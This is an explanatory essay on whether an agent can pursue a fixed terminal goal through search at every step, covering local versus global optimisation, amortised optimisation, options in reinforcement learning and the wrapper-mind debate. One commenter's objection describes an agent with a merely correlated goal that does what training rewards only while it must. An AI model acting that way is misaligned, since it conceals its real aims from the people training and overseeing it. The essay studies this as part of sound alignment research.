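# Local versus global optimisation: whether an agent can pursue a fixed terminal objective through search at every step

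## The distinction and the terms it needs

An agent is anything that takes in its situation and acts on it, such as a person, a dog or a chess program. Some agents search before they act, comparing several possible actions or plans and taking whichever comes out best. In discussions of AI safety, *local optimisation* means using search to get a particular task done. *Global optimisation* means choosing every action, over the agent's whole life, by searching for what best serves one fixed, final goal. People who worry about advanced AI have often imagined it as roughly a global optimiser, but whether any real agent could work that way is disputed.

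Ines, a hypothetical nurse, plans her trips using timetables. When she plays chess on Tuesdays, she thinks hard, often three moves ahead. She does most other things without such planning. For example, she makes coffee out of habit and goes to bed when she is tired.

The same woman could live the same week for a different reason. She eats porridge because she has worked out that it keeps her working longest at the hospital per penny. She sleeps seven hours because an eighth would lose more lives than it saved. She takes the trip and plays chess because a rested nurse makes fewer mistakes. She chooses everything she does, even which side of the street to walk on, by calculating what would save the most lives. Someone watching her might take weeks to notice the difference.

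### Local and global

The distinction comes from DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, who set it out most fully in *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* (2023). A local optimiser uses search or planning for specific tasks, such as making a good next move, winning a game of chess, planning a trip or solving a puzzle. The definition doesn't specify where the tasks come from. A task may be part of a larger one, as making a good move is part of winning a game, or it may arise from a habit. A global optimiser is an agent "consistently employing optimisation throughout a system's active lifetime to achieve fixed terminal goals". The example of the life-saver, including the eating and sleeping, is DragonGod's own.

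DragonGod classes humans as local optimisers. *DragonGod's Shortform*, a page of brief notes, gives the example of a journey from London to Edinburgh. DragonGod plans the journey with some care but does not pursue any single objective across a lifetime of choices.

An *objective function* assigns a score to each possible outcome or option. To optimise is to look for an option with a high score, or a low one if the score measures something to be avoided. For the calculating Ines, a plan's score is the number of lives she expects it to save. Saving lives is also her *terminal goal*, which means she pursues it for its own sake, whereas she values her health only because it helps her save lives.

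A *policy* is a function π that takes an agent's situation and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. Every agent has a policy, whether or not it deliberates. DragonGod extends the term to language models, whose policy takes in a prompt and returns probabilities for what comes next. A local optimiser's policy contains some search routines that run occasionally, while a global optimiser's whole policy is one big search.

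The *planning horizon* is how many steps ahead an agent considers when it chooses. Ines has a horizon of three moves when she plays chess. An agent's horizon is separate from its goal. The calculating Ines cares about lives saved forty years from now, but she may plan only a week ahead and rely on a rough guess for everything after that.

"Local" and "global" were an unlucky choice of words. A commenter pointed out to DragonGod that both already have a settled meaning in mathematics, where they describe how thoroughly someone has searched a single problem. Suppose a walker in thick fog is on a path with nine markers, at these heights in metres:

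200, 400, 600, 500, 300, 400, 700, 900, 800

The walker starts at the first marker, steps to a neighbouring marker if it is higher, and stops when neither neighbour is higher. Mathematicians call this procedure hill-climbing. The walker stops at the third marker, at 600 metres, because the markers on either side stand at 400 and 500. The third marker is a *local optimum*. The *global optimum* is the eighth marker, at 900 metres, but the walker would have to go down first to reach it, which the procedure does not allow.

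That example doesn't address how much of the walker's life the rule governs, and an optimiser can be global in one sense and local in the other. A program that solves a chess endgame exhaustively finds the global optimum in the mathematician's sense, but it is a local optimiser in DragonGod's sense because it handles one task. An agent that hill-climbed towards a single terminal goal with every act would be global in DragonGod's sense but stuck with local optima. Another reader took "global" to refer to physical space and objected that no process optimises globally, because information cannot travel faster than light. DragonGod conceded that the names were bad, explained that they came from the phrase "local objectives", and replaced them with "partial" (or "task-specific") and "total". With either pair of names, the contrast is in how much of an agent's activity the search covers.

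### Optimised behaviour and optimising mechanisms

The two versions of Ines differ in what goes on inside them, and a definition of optimisation has to either include that difference or ignore it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser entirely by its internal process. A system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function that it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none. The cap therefore has no goal, though it has a purpose in the sense that somebody optimised it to do something.

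DragonGod calls search of this kind *mechanistic* optimisation and requires the procedure to actually evaluate the objective, or an estimate of it, on the options it compares. *Behavioural* optimisation is a looser concept, defined only by results. A system optimises behaviourally if it steers the world into unlikely states where some objective function takes extreme values, provided the function is compact (can be stated briefly) and non-trivial.

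Both conditions are there for a reason, since without them everything optimises. Take any agent whatever, with any policy π, and define a score for doing action *a* after a history *h*:

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(h)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The agent earns 1 at every step, and no other behaviour could earn more, so it maximises U. Grace (2021), setting out an argument by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, gives the example of a creature that just twitches around on the ground. The creature also maximises a function of this sort. Hubinger and colleagues note that a bottle cap maximises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

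U just restates the policy in a different notation. Nobody can write it down without already knowing what the agent does in every situation, so we can't use it to predict anything. The compactness condition rules it out. "Save as many lives as possible" fits on one line and lets us predict what Ines will do in a flood, during a strike, or if she wins the lottery. The non-triviality condition is also needed, because a function that gives every state of the world the same score is as short as a function can be, and even a rock maximises it. Compactness comes in degrees, and nobody has said how long an objective can be before it stops counting as one, so the behavioural definition has no sharp boundary.

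*The ground of optimization* gives another behavioural definition that is not empty. It defines an optimising system as a closed physical system that tends to move from a broad range of starting points towards a small set of end states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A bottle cap fails this test because it does nothing to bring back water that has already spilled. A marble in a bowl seems to pass, even though it compares no alternatives, so a behavioural definition can exclude some systems and still not specify the mechanism.

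The mechanism matters most when circumstances change. If a flu outbreak fills the hospital on a Tuesday, the calculating Ines runs her sum again and skips chess, while the ordinary Ines may well go because it is Tuesday, unless something prompts her to stop and think. DragonGod similarly worries that treating every intelligent system as a pure searcher would produce wrong forecasts of how the system behaves in new conditions.

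The mechanistic definition has unresolved problems too. Hubinger and colleagues count people as optimisers, though it is far from clear that a human brain holds an explicit objective function in any one place. They also assume that internal search is enough to make a system's objectives coherent, but admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

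A habit can be the product of earlier search. The AI researcher Beren Millidge builds on this idea in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, which distinguishes two kinds of optimisation. In direct optimisation, an agent works out a good response on the spot by scoring alternatives against an objective. In amortised optimisation, it uses a lot of computation in advance to learn a mapping from situations to good responses, and each response then takes little computation. The term comes from accounting, where amortising a cost means spreading it over many uses.

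The direct kind has a short formula, here in the notation of Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*:

$$y^*(x)=\arg\min_{y} f(y;x)$$

For each new situation *x*, the agent searches the candidate responses *y* and returns the one with the lowest cost *f*.

The amortised kind takes two steps:

$$\phi^*=\arg\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}(y^*,h_\phi(x))\big]\qquad\text{then}\qquad \hat y(x)=h_{\phi^*}(x)$$

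Here *D* is a set of situations paired with good responses, and *h* is an adjustable function, typically a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its parameters φ. Training adjusts φ to minimise the average error *L* between the network's responses and the good ones. The agent then responds to a new situation by computing *h* once, without searching or evaluating the cost *f*. Amos calls such a model fully amortised and finds it remarkable that these models so often predict the solution to a problem without evaluating the problem's objective again.

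Millidge's formulas come from Bayesian statistics, where the task is to find a distribution *q* close to the posterior p(θ|x), which describes what one should believe about a hidden quantity θ after seeing data *x*. Direct inference minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL[q(θ) ‖ p(θ|x)], a measure of the gap between the two distributions, separately for each *x*. Millidge writes the joint probability p(x,θ) in place of the posterior, but for a given *x* this shifts the minimised quantity by the same constant for every *q*, so the best *q* does not change. In amortised inference, as Margossian and Blei (2024) describe it in *Amortized Variational Inference*, a single learned function maps each observation to its approximate posterior.

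Chess illustrates both kinds of optimisation. A direct chess program starts from the current position, builds a tree of possible moves and replies, scores the positions at the ends of the branches, and plays the move that leads to the best one. It builds a new tree for each move. Millidge notes that such a program can play arbitrarily well given only the rules and enough computing power. An amortised program is a network trained on millions of games that goes from board to move in one pass, much as a strong blitz player moves without time to calculate.

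A learned predictor can be much faster at the moment of use. For a batch of 1,024 inference problems, in a network that models handwritten digits, Amos reports that the predictor takes 0.4 milliseconds, while solving the problems from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds, about 20,000 times as long (Amos's headline figure is 25,000). But the predictor depends on its training data. Millidge argues that, with unlimited computing power, a direct optimiser would find the best solution, while an amortised one would end up with the best possible model of its training examples, which is only as good as the examples are. Good examples can also be hard to get. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, there is no list of correct actions to learn from, so the training has to rely on indirect signals.

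Most capable systems combine direct and amortised optimisation. AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, searches through moves, using learned networks to propose moves and estimate how good a position is, so the search needn't run to the end of the game. Amos uses the term *semi-amortised* for learned models that still use the objective as they run. DragonGod, in a summary of Millidge's post entitled *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* (2023), prefers to treat direct and amortised as the ends of a spectrum.

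Some programs are still hard to classify. A common kind learns an estimate Q(s,a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*, and then takes the action with the highest estimate. Millidge classes this as amortised optimisation because reward is used only during training. DragonGod counts the last step as mechanistic optimisation, though of the learned estimate rather than the reward itself. Both descriptions fit the program. Unlike a planner, it never works out what an action would lead to, and relies instead on the estimate it learned in training. Global optimisation in DragonGod's sense requires more, because each action must be chosen for its expected consequences for the terminal goal.

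Amortisation also means that the optimiser may be the process that produced the agent, rather than the agent itself. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, is a search that repeatedly makes small changes to a network's parameters in whatever direction reduces the error. Evolution keeps the organisms that reproduce. Both are *outer selection processes*, which produce agents by keeping what scores well. The resulting agent may act on *heuristics*, learned or inherited rules that usually work and that the agent applies without computing consequences. For example, Ines's dislike of touching hot pans protects her without any reasoning about burns.

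### Three claims in one question

Can an agent pursue a fixed terminal objective through search at every step? The question bundles together three claims about the agent, and they can come apart:

- *Fixity*: its terminal goal stays the same for as long as it acts.
- *Reach*: every action answers to that goal. The agent does what it does because doing so serves the goal, and it would drop any habit that it found to work against it.
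- *Search*: it picks each action, at the time of acting, by scoring alternatives for how well they would serve the goal.

A global optimiser satisfies all three claims, but the search claim can fail while the other two hold. Suppose a third Ines has had one terminal goal since she was nineteen, to save as many lives as she can, and nothing will ever change it. On the first Sunday of each month she reviews her habits one by one, the porridge, the tram, the seven hours, the chess, and replaces any that no longer serve the goal. For the rest of the month she doesn't calculate at all. She gets up when the alarm goes and plays chess on Tuesdays out of habit. Fixity holds because her goal never changes, and reach holds because she keeps each habit only for the sake of that goal. Search does not hold, because she does thousands of small things in a month and compares almost none of them with an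 alternative at the time.

She could be said to choose everything by search indirectly, since she searches over habits and the habits settle her actions. That is a fair description, but the search claim is about calculating afresh before every mouthful, which is a different and far larger job than reviewing forty habits once a month. A better objection is that a habit may go bad on the second of the month and do harm until the next review, so her actions are not always the best ones for her goal. But reach requires only that the goal be what keeps the habit in place, not that every action be the best one. How firmly the goal controls her habits depends on how often she reviews them and how well she judges them.

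The three claims can hold in other combinations too. If the calculating Ines woke on her fortieth birthday caring only about preserving medieval churches, and from then on calculated every act to that end, she would still satisfy reach and search, but not fixity. A retired engineer who spends every waking hour working out crosswords, train connections and bridge hands is always searching, but these tasks serve no common terminal goal. A perfect noughts-and-crosses program easily satisfies all three claims, because the game has only nine squares. DragonGod acknowledges that total optimisation is far more tractable in simple games. The hard question is about *bounded agents*, those with limited computation, memory, time and information, in a world as complicated as the real one.

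An argument against one of the claims may not affect the others. DragonGod's argument that global optimisation would take too much computation concerns search, and the third Ines could accept it without changing her habits. A fixed-goal wrapper is an outermost control loop that uses all of an agent's abilities for one goal that nothing inside the agent can change. It requires fixity and reach but does not require search at every step. Evidence that people's deepest goals shift over a lifetime counts against fixity in people, and would even if they calculated every move.

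## The case that a bounded agent cannot optimise globally

DragonGod argues that no agent with limited computing power could optimise globally in the real world. Suppose the calculating Ines wants only to save lives, and never wavers. Before each action, she still has to find out which of her options would save the most. She has too many plans to score and too little time to score them, and their distant effects are very hard to foresee. A bounded agent therefore has to act mostly on heuristics, however devoted it is to its goal.

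### Plans, time and consequences

An agent that searches has to compare whole plans, because the value of an act depends on what follows it. Running for the tram is only worthwhile if Ines then gets on. If she has *b* options at each step and looks *H* steps ahead, she has b^H plans to compare. Say that it takes *s* operations to predict and score one plan, that she can perform *R* operations a second, and that she must act within *T* seconds. She can compare every plan only if

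$$s\,b^{H}\le RT,\qquad\text{which means}\qquad H\le\frac{\log(RT/s)}{\log b}$$

The number of steps an agent can search exhaustively grows only with the logarithm of its computing power. Suppose a machine performs 10^18 operations a second, has one second to decide, faces ten options at each step and needs a million operations to score a plan. It can look 12 steps ahead, and a machine a billion times faster can look 21.

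An agent often has little time to choose an action. *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves*, by DragonGod, cites robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs, which must act within fractions of a second and sometimes hundreds of times a second. DragonGod acknowledges that people will wait longer for a better answer from a chatbot, and AI developers have since made much more use of this willingness to wait.

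Scoring a plan is the part whose computation is hardest to reduce. DragonGod asks how writing a forum post changes the expected number of future lives saved. The post might persuade a reader to change careers or waste an hour of a surgeon's time, and each outcome would have further effects. In chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow quickly, no amount of computation gives a useful long-range forecast.

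Decision theorists have a related worry about choosing by expected value. Leonard Savage, who gave the standard axioms for doing so when nobody knows the true probabilities, thought it "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside what he called a small world. Binmore (2017) explains in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that a small world is one in which the decision-maker can examine beforehand everything that might happen and what it would imply. Games are small worlds almost by definition, but science is not one. Binmore points out that nobody would blame Isaac Newton for failing to consider that a photon might be in two places at once. More computing power wouldn't have helped Newton, because he didn't know to consider that possibility. Ines has the same problem on a smaller scale, since she can't score outcomes that have never occurred to her.

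DragonGod's best example is a stubbed toe. A child who stubs her toe is more careful afterwards because it hurt. If she were instead a total optimiser for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how many copies of her genes she passes on, directly or through relatives), she would have to work out how a bruised toe affects her chances of having children fifteen or twenty years later, perhaps through a limp or an infection, and weigh that against the benefits of running across the room. She would have to do the same for every other bump and scrape, whereas pain makes her almost as careful without any thought.

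### What selection does for the agent

Pain works because, over many generations, animals that took no care of their bodies left fewer descendants. In DragonGod's account, the outer selection process evaluated the long-term consequences of injuries, so the child doesn't have to. The post's title refers to this division of labour, in which most of the consequentialism (choosing actions by their consequences) happens outside the agent.

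DragonGod gives three reasons why an outer selection process can do what the agent cannot. The first is that it has more computation. AI developers often use orders of magnitude more computation to train a model than to run it once, partly because a model has to be cheap to run to make money, and evolution draws on the lives of a whole population. The second is that it has more time. Training runs already lasted months in 2023, and DragonGod thought that little except the arrival of better hardware limited their length, whereas a finished model may have to answer in a second.

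The remaining advantage of selection is that it is easier than planning. An agent that plans must imagine many futures for each option and estimate how good they are, while selection acts on outcomes that have already happened. Evolution required no forecast of how a stubbed toe would affect fertility, because animals either left descendants or didn't. Selection also doesn't have to be repeated for each decision, since the agent can use the resulting policy in many situations.

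Commenters on the post questioned whether evolution does much selecting. One measured it in bits, where one bit means cutting the candidates by half. If half of all children die young, that is one bit per generation. Picking the single best of 100 million sperm would add about 26.5 bits, and an extreme case in which one man in a thousand fathers all the children would add another 10. The commenter doubled the total to 75 bits per generation to allow for anything left out. A programmer who writes a thousand lines of code in a day, with more than 75 bits in each line, easily exceeds that total.

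Another commenter replied that the programmer's bits and evolution's bits are not equivalent. Evolution tests a complete organism in a complicated environment, and no programmer can do a day's worth of selection on which brain designs produce intelligence. If that reply is right, the amount of computation matters less than DragonGod suggests, and testing against real consequences matters more.

Nobody has to calculate those consequences, but the lesson came from the deaths of the children with infected feet. A single life is also weak evidence, since a careful animal may be struck by lightning, so selection can separate good habits from good luck only over many lives. The lesson holds only while conditions stay roughly as they were. DragonGod notes that people have left the environment in which their bodies evolved, and suggests that culture now does some of the selecting.

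### Why expect a hybrid

Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, thinks that advanced AI is more likely to be a mostly amortised hybrid than to give up search altogether. One reason is that amortised responses take little computation. Another is that amortisation replaces a hard problem with an easier one. Working out the best response from scratch is often beyond current methods, especially in open-ended domains, whereas researchers know very well how to train a network on examples.

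Planning works best in narrow, fully known domains such as board games. It does worse when chance plays a large part, and when there are many possible actions, because the tree of plans branches more widely. It also does worse when the agent can see only some of what matters. Ines, for example, doesn't know which of her patients has an undiagnosed clot, so she has to plan for several possible states of the ward. Planners also struggle with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a brake, though Millidge suspects that this is only because nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

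The hybrid still uses direct search because search can cope with situations unlike the training examples. Millidge adds that people seem to work this way, acting on autopilot in familiar tasks and planning when something is new and important. He says he is "highly uncertain" that AI will turn out the same. If it does, AI systems will be local optimisers in DragonGod's sense.

### Counting the plans for one day

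Ines is awake for sixteen hours, which is 960 minutes. If she has ten options each minute, she has 10^960 possible plans for the day.

Lloyd (2002), in *Computational Capacity of the Universe*, estimated that all the matter in the observable universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations since the Big Bang. He started from the Margolus–Levitin theorem, which limits how fast any physical system can change from one distinguishable state to another. A system with average energy *E* above its lowest level can do so at most 2E/πħ times a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The energy of the matter we could in principle have observed is roughly its density ρ times c², where *c* is the speed of light, times the volume c³t³, where *t* is the age of the universe. Dividing by ħ gives operations per second, and multiplying by *t* gives the total:

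$$\text{operations}\approx\frac{\rho c^2\cdot c^3t^3}{\hbar}\cdot t=\frac{\rho c^5t^4}{\hbar}\approx 10^{120}$$

Lloyd used a density of about 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre and an age of about 10^10 years, and ignored small numerical factors. If a computer made of all this matter had been running since the Big Bang and needed only one operation to score each plan, it could have compared all of Ines's plans for the first 120 minutes of her day. Each further minute would need ten times as much computing.

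The number of possible plans depends on how finely we divide the day. With only two options a minute, there are still about 10^289 plans. With ten options an hour there are 10^16, which a large computer could list, but an agent that plans by the hour isn't choosing every action by search. Even with hourly planning, a year of such days has 10^5840 plans.

These numbers rule out listing every plan, but not methods that find the best plan without examining most of the others. If the value of each minute's choice didn't depend on the other choices, Ines could score ten options for each of 960 minutes, 9,600 scores in all, and take the best each time. If it depended only on her current state, such as where she is and how tired she is, she could start at bedtime and work backwards, recording the best thing to do from each state. With a million possible states, that takes about ten billion steps,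 which an ordinary computer can manage. But the number of states grows quickly with the number of facts they include. Twenty yes-or-no facts make about a million states, and 400 make more than 10^120.

Some enormous problems have been solved exactly. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* reports a round trip that takes 178 days on foot and proves that no shorter one exists. There are roughly 10^367,000 possible round trips, far more than the number of plans for Ines's day. Unlike Ines, though, the solvers had a table of the walking time between every pair of bars, and the bars' locations were fixed.

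At the other extreme, people design some problems to have no shortcuts. Omohundro (2014), in *The Whole Universe Can't Search 500 Bits*, used Lloyd's work to argue that even a superintelligence could not break a 500-bit cryptographic key by trying every possibility. There are about 10^150 such keys, and he put the capacity of the universe at 10^122 operations, a later figure of Lloyd's. A wrong key gives no hint about the right one, so each failed attempt rules out only that key. The method still matters, because a quantum computer running Grover's algorithm, which searches an unsorted collection in roughly the square root of the usual number of steps, would need only about 10^75 steps. Searching the possible plans for Ines's day this way would still take 10^480 steps, so she would have to rely on structure, such as the fact that most plans differ only in details that hardly matter.

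### Do the laws of physics prohibit it?

DragonGod's boldest claim is that total optimisation in the real world takes so much computation that the laws of physics prohibit it. In a short earlier note, *Mechanistic Utility Maximisers are Infeasible*, DragonGod says more cautiously that physics does not seem to permit a computer that could work out the optimal actions for a non-trivial goal within the lifetime of the universe, leaving aside exotic possibilities such as time loops. DragonGod admits, "I might be wrong on this, I don't know physics", and explains that the claim rests mostly on intuitions about how fast combinations multiply.

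Proving that a bounded agent cannot optimise globally would require knowing both how many operations the universe can perform and the fewest that any possible method would need. Lloyd estimated the first number. DragonGod offers only intuition for the second, and the count of 10^960 applies only to a method that lists every plan.

Lloyd also reads 10^120 as the minimum number of operations a quantum computer would need to simulate the whole history of the universe accurately. An agent is a small part of the universe, so it can't run that simulation. DragonGod is therefore right about physics if the agent's goal depends on the exact state of every particle, because the agent couldn't work out the results of even one action. But Ines cares about how many people live, and she can forecast that, as doctors do when they estimate survival rates, without tracking almost anything the particles do.

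Ines can also find the best action without an exact score. If a lorry is coming, she can see that stepping back is better than stepping forward without calculating how many lives either would save. When two options are so close that she can't rank them, she expects to lose little by picking the wrong one. Her choice won't always be optimal, but it can still serve her goal well.

*10 quick takes about AGI* objects more broadly that claims such as "ideal utility maximisation is computationally intractable" do not by themselves show a limit on what an AI can do. Theorems about hard problems usually concern methods that must solve every case. A particular case may contain a regularity to exploit, an approximate answer may be good enough, or the agent may find a way to avoid the problem. In the comments, the post's author pointed out that people design engines and computer processors, even though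 blind trial and error would run into a combinatorial explosion. A commenter objected that every approximation adds some uncertainty, which builds up over a long plan. That is true, but Ines doesn't have to fix her whole day at six in the morning. She can plan roughly, see what happens and plan again.

DragonGod's argument is therefore strong against an agent that uses search to find the exact best action before everything it does, but much weaker against one that pursues a single goal approximately, planning when the stakes are high and otherwise relying on habits that it checks against the goal. The version of Ines who reviews her habits once a month is an agent of the second kind, and her reviews take her a few hours a year.

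One commenter on DragonGod's post first suggested that the real disagreement was with people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They seem to expect that a self-improving system will eventually replace its learned heuristics with real-time search. After talking to DragonGod, the commenter agreed that explicit thought is slow, so a powerful AI would probably use heuristics for most decisions and save explicit thought for new situations and for improving the heuristics. A self-improving system could gain far more from finding better ways to plan than from listing plans faster, since a billionfold gain in speed adds only nine steps when each step has ten options.

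DragonGod did not present the argument as settled. The post is labelled "thinking out loud", and DragonGod took it down for a few days to refine it, remained dissatisfied and put it back because it contained "some kernel of insight". In the earlier note, DragonGod was also unsure whether real agents, which mix learned heuristics with some planning, converge on choosing whatever maximises a simple utility function as they improve. If they do, a very capable agent could behave much like the calculating Ines while doing only a little of her calculating.

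## The case that a fixed goal can direct an agent that mostly acts on learned habits

In his essay *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, Thane Ruthenis, who writes on AI safety forums, accepts DragonGod's point about computation but still expects training to push agents towards pursuing one fixed goal. His *wrapper-mind* is a general problem-solving ability attached to a measure of value that never changes, so it has the fixed-goal wrapper described above. Ruthenis defends fixity and reach, but not search at every step.

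### Planning with routines

A commenter on the post doubted that an agent choosing its outputs by direct optimisation could compete with one that follows learned heuristics, and linked to *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves*. Ruthenis replied that an agent can do both, by searching over the main features of a plan and leaving the details to habit. Someone who decides to make coffee as part of a larger plan doesn't plan each hand movement. A planner can treat any sufficiently reliable routine as a single action, and Ruthenis thinks people mostly work this way.

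Planning by routine would greatly reduce the calculation Ines has to do. If she picks one of ten activities for each waking hour, such as a ward round, a meal or a nap, the number of possible plans for her day falls from 10^960 to 10^16. The example machine from the previous section, which scores 10^12 plans a second, could compare them all in under three hours. That is physically possible, though too slow for planning the day each morning.

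Ines can plan a year in the same way by adding more levels, without comparing all 10^5840 hour-by-hour plans. Suppose she first chooses among ten kinds of month for each of the twelve months, which gives 10^12 plans. When a month arrives, she chooses among ten kinds of week for each of its four weeks, then ten kinds of day for each day of the week, and finally an activity for each hour. The counts for each level add instead of multiplying, so she compares about 4 × 10^18 plans over the year, nearly all of them hourly plans. This works only if she can judge roughly what a month of night shifts is worth before planning its hours.

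In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) worked out the mathematics of treating a routine as one action. They call the routine an *option*. An option consists of the situations in which the agent can start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each situation. In one of their examples, opening a door, the agent can start only where there is a door, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open. A single movement is an option that lasts one step, so the agent can mix movements and longer routines in one plan.

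To plan with options, the agent needs to know how much reward to expect while each one runs and where it is likely to end. The best value it can get from situation *s* is then

$$V^*_{O}(s)=\max_{o\in O_s}\Big[r^{o}_{s}+\sum_{s'}p^{o}_{ss'}\,V^*_{O}(s')\Big]$$

Here *O_s* is the set of options available in *s*, and *r* is the total reward the agent expects while option *o* runs, with later rewards counting for less. The term *p* is the probability that *o* ends in situation *s′*, reduced according to how long it takes to get there. The planner needs no information about the individual movements inside an option.

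Sutton and colleagues tested this on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, where a third of the agent's moves go in the wrong direction. They gave the agent eight options, each of which takes it from anywhere in a room to one of that room's two hallways. When the goal was in a hallway, two rounds of calculation with these options were enough to find the best policy. Two rounds with single steps gave correct values only for squares within two steps of the goal.

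When Sutton and colleagues moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway routines alone could not solve the task, because they end only in hallways. Adding single steps back in solved the problem, and four rounds of planning gave nearly correct values everywhere. Planning with routines finds the best plan the agent can build from them, but a better plan may exist outside that set. Too many routines, or badly chosen ones, can also slow planning.

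An agent can recover some of what it loses by following routines if it can abandon one partway through. In another test, the agent had to cross an open area using seven routines, each of which headed straight for a landmark. An agent that finished every routine took 600 steps to reach the goal, while the best possible route took 425. An agent that could switch as soon as another routine looked better cut the corners and took 474 steps. In a similar test, the agent had to move an object and bring it to rest at a target. Switching early reduced the time from over 200 steps to 121, because the object no longer had to stop halfway.

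At each step, the agent compares the value of continuing its current option, Q(s,o), with the value of choosing again, V(s), and switches if continuing is worth less. Sutton and colleagues prove that switching this way never makes the agent worse off on average, provided the values are correct. It also adds little computation, because the agent has already computed the values while planning.

Switching would help the version of Ines who reviews her habits once a month. If her tram stops behind an accident, she can get off and walk without waiting for her next review. An agent that checks at every step whether to switch also comes close to satisfying the search claim, though it compares stored estimates instead of looking ahead again. But Ines's estimates would be rough, and the proof does not cover an agent that switches because of a mistaken estimate.

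### Where new routines come from

A planner with a fixed set of routines will eventually meet a task that none of them fits. Ruthenis's main argument is about how training would deal with this. The argument applies to any outer selection process, including evolution, with any objective.

Ruthenis grants that such a process often has no reason to produce a wrapper-mind. A calculator does arithmetic correctly without pursuing anything. In more complicated environments, separate drives, each active in its own circumstances, can together serve as a good proxy for the objective. But he thinks any proxy will fail to match the objective in some situations. If the training environments vary enough, the agent will encounter one of these situations and score badly, and training will correct it. He concludes that only an agent aimed at the objective itself would keep scoring well.

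Ruthenis gives a more careful version in the comments, which starts from the agent's limited memory. If environments vary so much that the agent can't store heuristics for all of them, it has to work out new ones as it goes, so training has to build a *heuristic generator* that produces them. Ines has one, so if a flood closes the hospital and the staff move the patients to a school gym, none of her usual habits will fit, but she will have new ones within a few days.

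The generator could in principle produce heuristics for any purpose. Ruthenis argues that training would aim it at the objective, because heuristics that served another purpose would waste the agent's resources and lower its score. He adds that the generator would need to be able to suppress or rewrite older habits that had stopped working. Such an agent would satisfy fixity and reach even if it seldom planned.

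Ruthenis uses the boat-racing game CoastRunners as an example. He imagines training an agent on ordinary races, races in space, races with a real ship's controls, and contests in which it has to design the fastest ship or train the best pilot. Steering habits from the original game would be useless in most of these. The tasks have only winning in common, so the agent that does best is one that can work out what winning means in each contest and how to achieve it. Ruthenis means that the agent would want whatever the rewards consistently favour, which here is winning, rather than the reward signal itself.

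Ruthenis also argues that the agent would end up with no other goals. Some training environments would leave it with barely enough resources to succeed. An agent that used any of them on a second goal would fail there, and training would weaken that goal. But he says the strength of this correction depends on how much the second goal gets in the way. If Ines liked to hum on the ward, no patients would die because of it, so selecting nurses for lives saved would hardly affect the humming. The argument therefore works best against goals that use a lot of resources, and it needs training to include enough situations in which resources are scarce.

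Ruthenis does not expect training to produce a perfect wrapper-mind. He thinks the process could stop halfway, as he believes it did with people, or leave the agent with a goal that only resembles the objective.

### Objections from the commenters

Ruthenis claimed in the post that sufficiently varied training would "necessarily" produce an agent that pursues the objective. A commenter worried that this was circular. Whenever someone described a training process that produced a different kind of agent, Ruthenis could answer that the training wasn't varied enough or didn't select hard enough. If "hard enough" just means "hard enough to produce an agent that pursues the objective", the claim is true by definition and predicts nothing.

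Ruthenis conceded that he might have framed the point badly and offered the argument from limited memory instead. In that version, training is varied enough if the agent could not store heuristics for all of it. This is an independent test, so the argument is not circular. The commenter agreed that a capable agent would need some way to adapt to new situations. But the test shows only that the agent needs a generator, and Ruthenis still has to show that training would aim it at the objective.

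The same commenter complained that Ruthenis had confused how an agent is organised with what it wants. A clever agent that wants something only correlated with the objective can work out what its training rewards and do that for as long as it has to. It will score just as well as an agent that wants the objective for its own sake, so selection on scores can't separate the two. Ruthenis answered that such an agent would behave as if it were pursuing the objective except in unfamiliar situations, and that more varied training would leave fewer of those. The commenter replied that training can cover only a tiny part of what an agent might meet, and that the agent's real goal would decide what it did in the rest.

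Training can give an agent a different goal from the one intended. Ruthenis mentions an agent that researchers trained to find cheese in a maze, which learned to pursue something correlated with finding cheese. He expects that more varied training would have fixed this. Whether or not he is right, this objection matters mainly to people who want to give an AI a particular goal. It does not count against the idea that a fixed goal can direct an agent's habits, because an agent can pursue the wrong goal as single-mindedly as the right one.

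A more serious objection is that the generator might not need a single goal. The commenter suggested that an agent with many drives could use it as a tool. In a strange place, for example, a drive to return somewhere familiar could activate the generator, and the agent could store the resulting heuristics without otherwise changing. The commenter quoted nostalgebraist (2022), who argues in *wrapper-minds are the enemy* that human abilities are like general tools that we can use for many different goals. In the school gym, Ines's hunger could lead her to look for a kitchen, and her love of chess could lead her to look for an opponent, without either drive governing her whole life. The hallway routines are also tools of this kind, since Sutton and colleagues used the same eight for two different goals.

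Ruthenis was unsure whether the generator would be a fixed wrapper or would emerge from the drives themselves, and he expected the truth to be messier than either. But he argued that the difference might not matter much. If a collection of drives always steered the agent towards the objective, the agent would act like a wrapper-mind. If the drives sometimes failed to do so, the agent would score worse than a wrapper-mind, and training would turn it into one, provided that a series of small improvements led there.

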